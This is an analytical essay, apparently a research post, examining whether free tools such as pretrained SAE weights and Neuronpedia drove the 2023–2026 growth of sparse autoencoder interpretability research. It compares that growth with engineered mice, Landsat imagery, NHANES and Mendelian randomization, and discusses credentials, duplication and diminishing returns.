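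According to MATS's *Adam Karvonen*, Karvonen and Can Rager joined Nanda's group in summer 2024 as part of the next cohort to work on evaluating SAEs, which led to SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In the February 2025 call, Nanda suggested that applicants try other methods on SAEBench, and asked how much of an improvement there really was in Matryoshka SAEs, a design that another trainee, Bart Bussmann, had helped invent. Nanda recommended that applicants who wanted to compare a model before and after further training start from code and crosscoders (SAEs trained on two models at once) that three more trainees had published.

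Each cohort thus made the next SAE project easier, while projects on topics without such tools stayed as hard as before. This would have drawn newcomers to SAEs even if the remaining questions had been no better than those elsewhere. The same process could also produce better science. SAEBench let people find out when a new design was no improvement, and a trainee on a later MATS project had Claude work on the synthetic benchmark described in the previous section.

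Trainees who shared tools didn't always know about each other's work. MATS found that one group had unknowingly started extending an earlier trainee's research, and staff had not introduced them. If a programme with a few dozen people at a time can miss this overlap, researchers working alone in different countries are likely to miss many more.

### What a small paper is worth to its author

Nanda says that public research is a newcomer's best credential because it shows that the person can finish a project and find something out. Trainees seem to agree. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, more than 60 per cent said that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, down from about 75 per cent after the previous summer's round. It was still the most common obstacle that winter.

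Selection data are consistent with those perceptions. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts of applicants and recommended that reviewers keep looking at publication records, which it called the most consistent signal across cohorts. But all the information in an application combined explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of trainees. A paper can therefore help an applicant get a place even if it doesn't predict very well how they will do in the programme.

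Suppose a trainee has ten weeks and two possible projects. Testing a released SAE on a new dataset has an 80 per cent chance of producing a paper that adds one unit of knowledge. Finding out why SAEs miss a particular concept has a 20 per cent chance of producing a paper that adds ten. The second project has a higher expected value for the field, at 2 units against 0.8, but the first is four times as likely to produce a paper. Someone whose next job depends on a publication would be sensible to choose the first. Trainees have reason to worry about finding work, since three of the 18 people who answered MATS's follow-up survey were still without work five months after the extension ended.

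Mentors can reduce this pressure by rewarding the harder project. Nanda, who trains and hires researchers, says that a careful negative result counts for more than a weakly supported positive one. That helps people who apply to Nanda, but it helps less when a reviewer has hundreds of applications to read and little time to judge each paper.

The best defence of these small projects is that they train people. On this view, a first paper is mainly a way to learn to design experiments and abandon bad ideas, and its topic hardly matters. Trainees in the winter 2023–24 round rated themselves about 1.5 points out of ten higher for technical skill by the end, and 1.35 points higher for research taste. In a later survey, 72 per cent of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. These are participants' own impressions, and MATS warns that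 its 2025 survey of 123 alumni was voluntary and attracted mostly engaged and successful people.

MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety or related security research. Some would have entered the field anyway. About a quarter of the winter 2023–24 trainees expected that, without MATS, they would have been doing alignment research on their own, and 13 per cent expected that they would have been doing it with another mentor.

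Conmy's career is an example of skills carrying over from one topic to another. Conmy trained under Nanda at MATS, mentored Bloom's SAE project, and later led a team at Google DeepMind on practical uses of interpretability. But Nanda has observed that trainees often stay in the field they worked in at MATS, so their choice of a first topic can affect several years of their research.

How much a newcomer learns from a first SAE project probably depends on which parts they do. Loading a released SAE and labelling some latents gives little practice in the skills that carry over to other topics. Comparing the latents with a linear probe and then trying to prove the labels wrong gives much more practice, but also makes the project more likely to end without a positive result to publish.

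## How much did SAE research grow, and did easy entry cause it?

SAE research grew quickly between 2023 and 2026, but so did most research on language models. Nobody seems to have published a count of SAE papers by newcomers, so we have to infer the effect of easy entry from figures on wider groups of papers. These figures suggest that free tools did not start the growth in SAE research. The tools probably added to it somewhat, and they gave people who already wanted to study language models a reason to choose SAEs.

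### What researchers have counted

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which runs alongside the big machine learning conferences, rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The workshop accepts papers on any way of studying a model's internals, so these are not counts of SAE papers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* plans the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to the field, which is much broader than SAEs.

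Single-author papers rose from about 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026, or from roughly 13 papers to 190, and made up more than a quarter of the increase in submissions. But people who work alone aren't necessarily new to the field, since an experienced researcher with a coding agent may no longer need a co-author. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one also rose, from 6 per cent to 19 per cent. Even so, about 650 people were first author on exactly one submission in 2026, compared with about 134 in 2024, so most of the growth came from additional people.

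*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at the main ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers. MATS led 48 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation. Even if all 48 were about interpretability, they would make up only 7 per cent of the interpretability papers.

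Most authors had no visible link to specialist AI safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 (16 per cent) had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list. By the post's estimate, it missed about 10 per cent of such links, and correcting for this raises the share to about 17 per cent. These figures exclude workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where newcomers often publish first, so they probably understate trainees' contribution.

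*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts preprints that match search terms for mechanistic interpretability, SAEs or probing. It found 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025 (the match with the conference total is a coincidence). The search combines the three topics, so a rise in probing papers would look the same as a rise in SAE papers.

Totals also depend heavily on the database. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, an index of formal publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The preprint search found eleven times as many for 2024, partly because it used more search terms. Both searches show fast growth, but neither reliably measures the field's size.

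The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues provides the only one of these counts restricted to SAEs. It includes 1 study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn that this is not a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, kept 138 of 194 candidates, and dated each study by the version they cited. For example, Gao and colleagues' paper came out in June 2024, but the survey dates it to 2025, when it appeared at a conference. The figures are useful as a minimum for the number of SAE studies.

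A researcher could count newcomers directly. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a dataset of accepted ICML papers with their authors, abstracts and keywords. The researcher could search it for SAE papers and check whether each first author had published on interpretability before. The dataset excludes rejected papers, workshop papers and blog posts, so the researcher would need to add those before drawing conclusions about newcomers.

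### What else could explain the growth?

Free tools caused the wave of SAE research if there would have been little of it without them. They amplified the wave if it was coming anyway and they made it larger. They influenced the choice of topic if they drew people to SAEs who would otherwise have done a different project. The tools could have had more than one of these effects, and there are at least five other possible explanations for the wave.

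- Prominent laboratory results. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* mentions Golden Gate Claude in explaining why SAEs became popular. If results like this drove the growth, papers should have surged after May 2024, including papers on models that had no free SAEs.
- An influential mentor. The same post gives much of the credit to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. In that case, growth should have been concentrated among Nanda's trainees and their collaborators, and should have slowed once Nanda became less enthusiastic.
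- The growth of machine learning. If SAEs simply shared in a general expansion, SAE papers should have increased at about the same rate as other papers on language models.
- AI coding and writing tools. These would have had their largest effect in 2025 and 2026. They would have increased output on any topic that a person can study with a computer, and made it easier to write a paper alone.
- Real promise. If SAEs were simply a good idea, well-equipped researchers should have kept choosing them after comparing them fairly with other methods.

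If easy entry was the main cause, SAE research should have grown after the releases, grown most on the models with free SAEs, and kept growing for as long as the tools were available, even after experts lost interest.

Grants are unlikely to explain the growth. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $764 million in AI safety grants, of which only $1.04 million went specifically to interpretability. The $1.04 million excludes what AI companies spent on their own teams and what funders gave to general training programmes, but it suggests that project funding was not what attracted newcomers.

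### Growth compared with the rest of AI research

Submissions to machine learning conferences grew greatly over the same period (ICML, 2026; ICLR, 2026; Paper Copilot, *ICML statistics*). *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed accepted papers at five conferences and found that the number with "language model" among their keywords nearly quadrupled in two years. The table compares these figures with the counts for interpretability. A dash marks a year with no comparable figure.

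| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability workshop submissions | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| ICML submissions (Paper Copilot; ICML for 2026) | – | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 |
| ICLR submissions (Paper Copilot; ICLR for 2026) | – | 7,304 | 11,672 | 19,525 |
| Preprints on mechanistic interpretability, SAEs or probing (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | 125 | 257 | 657 | – |
| AI safety preprints (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | – |
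| Accepted papers on language models (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 944 | – | 3,720 | – |

The workshop ran alongside ICML in both 2024 and 2026. Between those years, ICML's submissions rose 2.6-fold, while the workshop's rose 5.6-fold. If the workshop had grown at ICML's rate, it would have received about 365 submissions in 2026 instead of 801. General growth therefore accounts for about a third of the increase, and the rest must come from something more specific to interpretability.

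However, 69 to 77 per cent of the increase in interpretability preprints from 2023 to 2025 matches the growth of larger fields. There were 657 interpretability preprints in 2025. There would have been about 493 if they had grown at the same rate as language-model papers, and about 536 if they had grown at the rate of safety preprints. The comparison with language-model papers is rough, because conference acceptances and preprints may grow at different rates. Neither comparison shows what happened within interpretability, where SAEs went from almost nothing to a major topic. If many SAE researchers would otherwise have studied something else in the field, the total could have grown at an ordinary rate while SAE research grew much faster.

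The two measures differ partly because the workshop figures include 2026. Workshop submissions rose 2.5-fold between the last two editions, which were seven months apart. By then, newcomers had already been able to download pretrained SAEs for about two years. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 during those months, but AI coding and writing tools are a more likely reason for such a sudden jump, since ICML's submissions also doubled within a year. The rise in single-author papers fits this explanation because it also happened outside interpretability. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general journal, single-author papers increased 13-fold in one year.

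Sudden growth is common in AI research. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, though reinforcement learning grew steadily. A topic can therefore grow fivefold in two years without being unusual for the field. Easy entry could still be a cause, because language models and diffusion models also came with free weights and code. Khanbayov and Kurban mention easier publishing, investment and a larger research community as possible reasons for the general growth, but don't try to separate their effects.

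### Did interest come before the tools?

Researchers were interested in SAEs before newcomers had good tools. Nanda posted the replication of Anthropic's work on 23 October 2023, less than three weeks after the original appeared. Nanda's trainees were learning about SAEs by November, before Bloom released the GPT-2 weights. Neuronpedia was announced later, on 25 March 2024, and SAE-Vis, a dashboard library, on 31 March.

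Trainees and mentors who already worked on SAEs built several of the early tools, so those tools were partly a result of early interest in SAEs. Without that interest, there might have been nobody to write the libraries that later made it easy to enter the field.

The order of events is much less informative about the larger growth that followed, because the tools, the publicity and the evidence that SAEs worked on large models all arrived within about six months. Between February and August 2024, newcomers gained access to Bloom's weights, Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope. In the same months, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude, and OpenAI published its SAE for GPT-4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also dates the use of SAEs on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

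Yearly counts can't separate the effect of easy entry from that of interest in results such as Golden Gate Claude. Interpretability preprints grew more slowly than safety preprints as a whole in 2024 (2-fold against about 2.5-fold) but faster in 2025 (2.6-fold against 1.7-fold). If newcomers took six months to a year to turn a free tool into a paper, easy entry would produce this pattern. But someone who saw Golden Gate Claude in May 2024 and decided to study SAEs would also have published in 2025.

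Monthly counts would help more, especially if someone compared models. Suppose SAE papers on Gemma 2 rose sharply a few months after Gemma Scope was released, while SAE papers on similar models without free SAE weights did not. Publicity about SAEs would have affected both groups, so the difference would be better evidence that the weights mattered.

### Which models did researchers choose?

Recent SAE papers tend to use models with free SAEs, at least among the examples that are easy to check. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studies GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using a published SAE for each, including one of Bloom's from 2024. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) also uses published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Both papers date from October 2026, when GPT-2 was seven years old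 and Gemma 2 was more than two. Researchers interested in how the latest models work would have had little reason to choose either, apart from the ready-made tools and the earlier results for comparison.

The earlier results matter because researchers also return to familiar models for reasons unrelated to SAEs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, chose its four models partly for their prominence in the field. It described GPT-2 small as extensively studied, which was already true before anyone released SAEs for it. It also included Qwen 2.5, which performed well for its size but which interpretability researchers had not yet studied much. Being capable and available evidently isn't enough for a small model to attract a large literature, but we can't tell from this contrast how much of the difference was due to SAEs.

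Two papers and a benchmark are also too small a sample to measure concentration. A better test would compare how often Gemma 2 is used in SAE papers and in interpretability papers that use other methods. If the rates were equal, the free SAEs would probably not be the reason for choosing it. If SAE papers used it much more, the free SAE weights would have influenced the choice of model, though some researchers may have decided to study SAEs first and looked for free weights afterwards.

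The October papers also show why it is hard to divide the credit between free SAEs and AI agents. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* used AI agents to help with ideas, code and drafting. An agent can do much more in a day when it can download an SAE than when it has to train one. Suppose a topic would normally produce 100 papers a year, and either free SAEs or agents alone would double this to 200. If the effects multiply, the two together produce 400. Each tool by itself accounts for 100 of the 300 additional papers, and the other 100 exist only because researchers had both. Free SAEs therefore deserve credit for more than 100 of the additional papers, but not for all 300.

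### Why did linear probes attract less excitement?

Newcomers to SAE research seem to have wanted more than an easy project. If ease of entry were enough to explain the growth, linear probes should have attracted at least as many newcomers as SAEs in 2024. A probe is simpler to train, needs no dictionary, and works on any model whose activations a researcher can read. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying one first when the researcher already knows what to predict. Yet SAEs were the main interest of applicants to Nanda's programme.

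However, Barez and colleagues describe probing research as having already flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's activations. By 2024, someone choosing a first project would have found many of the obvious probing papers already written. Both methods were easy to use, but SAEs were also new. The comparison is therefore evidence that ease of use alone is not enough to attract a crowd, though any method that is both new and easy to use might still attract one.

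Newcomers may also have liked being able to start without choosing a property to look for. With a pretrained SAE, they can browse thousands of latents until something catches their attention. This may have appealed to them partly because they might find something unexpected, which would count as real promise, and partly because they didn't need a research question to begin, which would count as easy entry. Both reasons could have influenced the same person.

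### What happened after leading researchers stepped back?

By December 2024, Nanda was discussing the biggest problems with SAEs in a public talk, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving them lower priority. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes that announcement as the apparent turning point in how people felt about the method. It also reports that Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and turned to breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations.

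The field does not seem to have simply followed these researchers, because the number of papers would eventually have fallen. Lamsiyah and colleagues found 66 studies from 2026 by mid-October, compared with 53 from all of 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), from May, cites Google DeepMind's negative results, so at least some researchers chose to work on SAEs knowing about the doubts. Work from 2026 is a better test than the 2025 figures, because many papers published in 2025 began in 2024, and the preprint count could include people who had followed Google DeepMind from SAEs to probes.

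Ten of those 13 additional studies are in the survey's category for speech and multimodal work, such as models that handle images as well as text. The number on everything else rose only from 52 to 55, and the number mainly about dictionary design fell from 12 to 10. The survey is too selective for these differences to establish a trend. But if they reflect the wider literature, SAE research lasted partly because people applied the method to new kinds of data. That pattern is consistent with incremental extension, but also with the method being useful elsewhere.

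Some leading researchers also stayed. Anthropic presented a new SAE variant in June 2026, and even Google DeepMind published a much larger set of free SAEs nine months after lowering its priority for the research. Newcomers in 2026 therefore had better tools than those in 2024, but also more doubts to consider. The continued work and the small share of safety papers with links to the main safety organisations both count against the idea that SAE research depended on Nanda's personal enthusiasm. Easy entry could explain the continued work, but the growth of machine learning or the possibility that SAEs are worth studying could explain it almost as well.

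### Cause, amplifier or selector?

The case that free tools started the growth is weak. Researchers took up SAEs before good public weights were available, and the early tools came largely from people already working on SAEs. Anthropic's results and Nanda's training programme better explain that first stage, although Nanda's replication, with its free weights and notebook, was an early attempt to make entry easier.

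The tools probably amplified growth most among people outside the large laboratories. Someone without a mentor or a large computing budget could already read about SAEs, but could not have studied every layer of Gemma 2 without Gemma Scope. Some of those projects would not have happened otherwise. The number is unknown but, judging by preprint counts, may be modest. If interpretability preprints had grown only as fast as language-model papers, there would have been about 164 fewer in 2025, a quarter of that year's total. Even if free SAE tools were responsible for all of these, the other three quarters would need another explanation. As an estimate of the tools' effect, 164 could be too low if interpretability would otherwise have grown more slowly than language-model research, and too high if AI coding tools or the publicity around SAEs produced much of the excess.

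The tools seem to have mattered most by steering people toward SAEs rather than other methods. A beginner in late 2024 who wanted to study a language model could have trained probes, traced a circuit or looked at neurons, but an SAE project came with weights, worked examples and often a mentor who knew the method. The recent papers on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 suggest that ready-made tools still influence what people study. This explanation would also account for why SAEs became one of the main topics in interpretability while the field as a whole grew only somewhat faster than those around it. The evidence is circumstantial, but the explanation can be tested. If another method gets free weights, a simple library and good tutorials, many of the people who would have written SAE papers should write about that method instead.

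## What happened in other sciences when tools or data became cheap?

Other sciences offer better evidence about the effects of easier entry than yearly counts of SAE papers do, because some of their tools became cheaper suddenly and only for certain topics. Easier access to engineered mice and satellite images brought in new researchers, who took research in new directions. Free health data and ready-made software led to thousands of formulaic papers, many of them poor. SAE research resembles both cases in some ways.

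### Mice and satellite images

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice: Onco mice, which are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont's licences restricted sharing and gave the company a claim on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that let academics use the mice without royalties, share them under a simple contract and order them from the non-profit Jackson Laboratory.

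Each type of mouse has a paper that first described it, so citations to that paper give a rough measure of later research with the mouse. In a draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) tracked citations to 2,223 of these papers until 2006. The agreements covered about a tenth of the papers, and the rest formed the comparison group. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they estimated that the agreements increased citations to the covered papers by 24 per cent, relative to the number expected if those citations had grown at the same rate as the comparison group's.

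Much of the increase came from people who were new to the mouse. Citations from senior authors who had never cited the mouse's paper rose by 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent from those who had. Keywords that were new to work on that mouse rose by 26 per cent, while familiar keywords did not change measurably. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (2016) also reports new researchers and more varied research, and adds that open access did not reduce the creation of new mice.

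However, a "new" author in this study might have run a mouse laboratory for decades, so the results are better evidence that cheap tools let established scientists change direction than that they help beginners.

The effect also depended on which obstacle the agreement removed. Few researchers could get Cre-lox mice before 1998. Afterwards, citations to the Cre-lox papers roughly doubled in basic-research journals but didn't clearly change in applied ones. The Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing Onco mice despite DuPont's terms, so the Onco agreement mainly removed the company's claim on commercial results. Citations to the Onco papers rose by 56 per cent in applied journals, with no clear change in basic-research ones.

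In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Stern and Furman (2013) studied biological resource centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries" for life scientists. According to Murray and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that depositing a cell line in such a centre increased later research based on it. Stern told MIT News that access to materials makes later results more precise as well as cheaper. Published SAE weights may bring a similar benefit, since two teams that use the same dictionary can compare their findings directly.

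The best evidence about newcomers comes from Landsat, a NASA programme that has taken satellite images of the Earth since 1972. A private operator ran it from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing the images. The US government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 papers to the places they studied. Clouds and technical faults had left some areas with many more good images than others, so cheaper access should have helped research on the well-covered areas most. The number of papers on those areas tripled relative to poorly covered ones. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold, though these were very rare to begin with.

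Teams new to Landsat were the first to use it to study 3,982 places, about twice as many as experienced teams. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was still 15 per cent more likely to cover a new place. Their papers also averaged 2.49 words that had not appeared in earlier Landsat abstracts, against 1.73 for experienced teams. One group of these words concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail that helps spread an infectious disease in China. Nagaraj and colleagues call these differences descriptive, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between areas.

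Many of the newcomers' papers were probably incremental, because they applied familiar images to one more place. They could still be valuable, because places differ and people need to know about particular ones. An SAE paper on one more model or dataset can be defended in the same way only if somebody needs to know about that model or dataset.

Landsat images were also still expensive in 1995, even after the price cut. Nagaraj and colleagues calculate that a typical study needed at least six images, which together cost $15,000. That is about seven times the estimate given earlier for a whole SAE project in late 2024, including the newcomer's time. A newcomer to Landsat research needed either a strong reason to spend that much or a contact who would share images.

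### Health surveys and genetic databases

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from about 10,000 people every two years through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. The data are free, and programmers have written packages that fetch and analyse them automatically. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used the survey to link one factor with one health condition. Their paper, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, reports an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

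Such papers can easily report links that don't exist. By the usual standard, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong less than one time in twenty. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, so somebody who tested all of them against depression could expect about 35 significant links even if none were real.

Twenty-eight of the papers reported links with depression, each judged by itself. Suchak and colleagues tested them as one batch using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for each. In a batch of 28, the limit is about 0.00045 multiplied by the result's rank. Two results with p-values of 0.008 tied for 14th and 15th place. Both failed, because the limit is about 0.007 for 15th place and lower for 14th. Only 13 of the 28 passed.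 The correction was lenient in one respect, because it did not include failed tests that nobody had published.

Free data can't fully explain the surge, since NHANES and some of the packages had been available for years. Suchak and colleagues suspect AI tools and paper mills, which sell low-quality or fabricated papers to people who need publications. Before 2021, 2 of the 25 papers had a main author based in China, but from 2021 onwards 292 of 316 did. The data were free everywhere else too, so local pressure to publish or a few organised groups probably explain more of the surge than free data does.

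In a follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that linked the same factor with the same condition in the same population. They found 411 between January 2021 and July 2025. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In one year, six papers linked chronic kidney disease with the oxidative balance score. Even so, 88 per cent of the 3,465 papers on the topics they searched did not meet their definition of redundancy.

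Repetition can also mislead readers who judge a claim by how often it appears. Maupin and colleagues found three simple papers linking low vitamin D with depression, and a more careful analysis in which the link disappeared after adjustment for diet and access to food. Other authors had cited the simple papers 15 times as often as the more careful one.

Mendelian randomization, a method for studying causes of disease, has had a larger flood of papers. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises vitamin D levels divides a population into groups, somewhat as a clinical trial would. If people with the variant also get less of a disease, vitamin D may be protecting them. The simplest estimate of vitamin D's effect on the disease is the variant's effect on the disease divided by its effect on vitamin D levels. Both effects are often listed in free tables from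 earlier genetic studies, so a researcher can calculate the estimate without collecting any data.

Researchers published about 100 Mendelian randomization papers a year in the mid-2010s and more than 3,000 in 2023. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) counted around 16,000 such papers published by mid-2025 in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*. They reviewed about a hundred of the most recent and judged that a large majority showed signs of low quality. An automated platform for these analyses grew from about 20,000 users in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. Searches per user also rose sharply, which may mean people were trying many combinations until one gave a significant result.

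About 90 per cent of the new users were in China, but incentives there don't fully explain the increase. Between 2020 and 2024, Mendelian randomization's share of submissions to the *European Journal of Epidemiology* roughly tripled in both China and the UK, from 7.9 to 21.5 per cent of those from China and from 6.0 to 17.8 per cent of those from the UK.

The software also did some good. Hemani and colleagues think it has probably reduced simple analytical errors, and authors from 62 countries have now led papers using the method, up from 45 in 2020. But the software can't settle whether a research question makes sense, and a paper may be "meaningless even if it is technically flawless" (*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization*, 2024). Many of the possible results are already online, and Hemani and colleagues argue that a paper offering only another standard calculation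 from published tables probably adds nothing. An SAE paper that only repeated the labels on Neuronpedia would have the same problem.

### When early success narrows the search

Easy access to earlier results can also narrow research even when every paper is sound. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models people choosing among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project tried. Any number of people can choose the same project without reducing its value to the others.

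In one example, five people face five projects. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15, for an average of 3.6. With no information, the five people each try a different project. They have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one worth 15, and each person earns about 14.6 on average over two rounds.

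The outcome is worse if they learn at the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns a certain 12. A person who explores first earns 3.6 on average from the first choice, then has a 20 per cent chance of earning 15 from the second and otherwise falls back on the 6, for an expected total of 11.4. So everyone chooses the 6, nobody finds a 15, and each person earns about 2.6 less than the group would have averaged without knowing about the 6.

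Real people behaved in much the same way. Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 participants, in groups of five, search for gems behind five mountains. Revealing a medium-value gem at the start cut the chance of finding the best gem by 56 per cent and the group's earnings by about 5 per cent. The effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain, because the others then had to look elsewhere.

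Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if they had found only weak candidates. For example, a 1982 study linked Tangier disease to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates, and researchers did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Diseases with moderate early leads might have been harder to solve, so Hoelzemann's team also used the overlap between human and mouse genes, which made some genes cheaper to study first. This overlap concentrated research on certain genes, although another study found that access to laboratory mice widened research.

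SAEs could correspond to the project worth 6 in the model. Golden Gate Claude showed that they could do something impressive, and a newcomer could still get credit for a paper when many others were writing similar ones. But for the model to apply, there must also be a better project that nobody has tried, and nobody knows whether interpretability has one. Free weights also differ from the information in the model because they make a project cheaper as well as less uncertain.

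### What journals did

The *European Journal of Epidemiology* now sends Mendelian randomization papers to reviewers only if their authors have completed a standard reporting checklist. Other journals have issued their own rules, such as *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025), which is meant to prevent paper mills, duplicate publications and misuse of statistics. Suchak and colleagues proposed that data providers require registration, as the UK Biobank does, and that papers quote an account number that others can check, which would make it slightly harder to start publishing from free data.

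Nobody yet knows how well these measures work. Maupin and colleagues warn that publishers' restrictions may have diverted poor papers to other outlets or datasets without reducing their number. They also used AI models to rewrite published NHANES papers with altered numbers. Each of the three fakes took about two hours to produce and scored below the usual warning levels in a leading plagiarism detector. They did not test whether the fakes would get past an editor or reviewers.

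Journals also have to watch for poorly tested new methods. Hemani and colleagues describe how prominent journals published results from a non-linear form of Mendelian randomization. Those results entered clinical guidelines before other researchers found serious flaws and the original papers were retracted. In *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024) therefore want reviewers to demand positive and negative controls, which are test cases with known answers. For an SAE paper, the random-weights comparison described earlier can serve as a negative control.

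### How SAEs compare

The table compares the cases on four points. The entries are judgements, and those for SAEs describe the position in 2026.

| | Does the tool fix the question? | Is there a cheap test of truth? | Do authors gain from any paper? | Can output be automated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered mice | No | No | To some extent | No |
| Landsat images | No | Sometimes | To some extent | Hardly, in the 1990s |
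| NHANES | Partly, through standard software | No | Often, under pressure to publish | Yes |
| Mendelian randomization | Largely | No | Often, under pressure to publish | Yes |
| SAEs | Partly | For some claims | Newcomers often do | Increasingly |

Researchers can use an SAE to study almost anything about a model, much as they can use Landsat images to study any visible place. But the libraries and tutorials make projects like the Paris example far easier than other projects. An author can produce another paper by changing the concept or the model, just as an author using NHANES data can change the factor or the disease.

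The lack of an easy test doesn't produce a flood of papers by itself, since mouse research has no such test either. Getting a result from mice takes a lot of work, and so does checking it. With NHANES, getting a result now takes very little work but checking one still takes a lot, and the same was true of the SAE experiments described earlier. Epidemiologists can't rerun a person's life with one thing changed. SAE researchers have a great advantage here, because they can change one latent, run the same text through the model again and compare the results within minutes, although an effect alone doesn't prove that the latent's label is right.

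Newcomers to interpretability also have different incentives from paper mills. A newcomer needs a paper or two as a credential and then has reason to do more impressive work, while a paper mill earns money from every paper it sells. If SAE authors mostly want credentials, the literature should contain many small first papers by different people, and fewer long series of near-copies from the same source.

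Since 2024, AI agents have made SAE research more like health-database research in how automated it is. NHANES is therefore a poor guide to the start of the SAE wave but a better one to its later growth.

The contrast between the two groups of cases is also less clear than the table suggests, because researchers measured different things. Murray and colleagues and Nagaraj and colleagues looked for variety but did not check how many of the new findings were false. Suchak and colleagues searched for formulaic papers, yet those papers covered 138 health conditions and 169 factors, which somebody counting new keywords might mistake for healthy variety. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of measure to the same literature. For SAEs, that means counting how many papers study the same question in the same model and how many new topics first-time authors introduced.

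A pretrained SAE is an uncertain interpretation of a model, whereas a Landsat image records actual light from the ground and an engineered mouse actually has the altered gene. If the Gemma Scope dictionaries miss an important concept, projects that rely on them will tend to miss it too, and their agreement will make the gap harder to notice.

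## Does a flood of papers show that a research line is exhausted?

Cheap tools led to varied new research with mice and satellite images, but also to thousands of near-identical papers from health surveys. The number of papers on a topic is therefore a poor guide to what remains to be found. Papers can multiply while their average value falls for at least four reasons, and in some of these cases an able researcher can still discover plenty. But even when easy entry explains the growth, enough newcomers can exhaust a research line that was rich when they arrived.

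### Four reasons for falling returns

Economists who study growth use a short formula for how quickly researchers find new ideas. The version that Ekerdt and Wu (2026) give in an appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* amounts to

new ideas per year = χ × (Lq)^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, q is their average ability and A is the stock of ideas that people have already found. The constant χ sets how productive the research is in general. The exponents λ and φ set how much difference extra researchers and existing ideas make. Each of the four reasons corresponds to a different part of the formula.

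- Duplication is a loss of value because several teams do the same work at once, and it makes λ less than 1. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call it "stepping on toes", and give the example of two researchers who independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as much. The loss disappears if people spread out.
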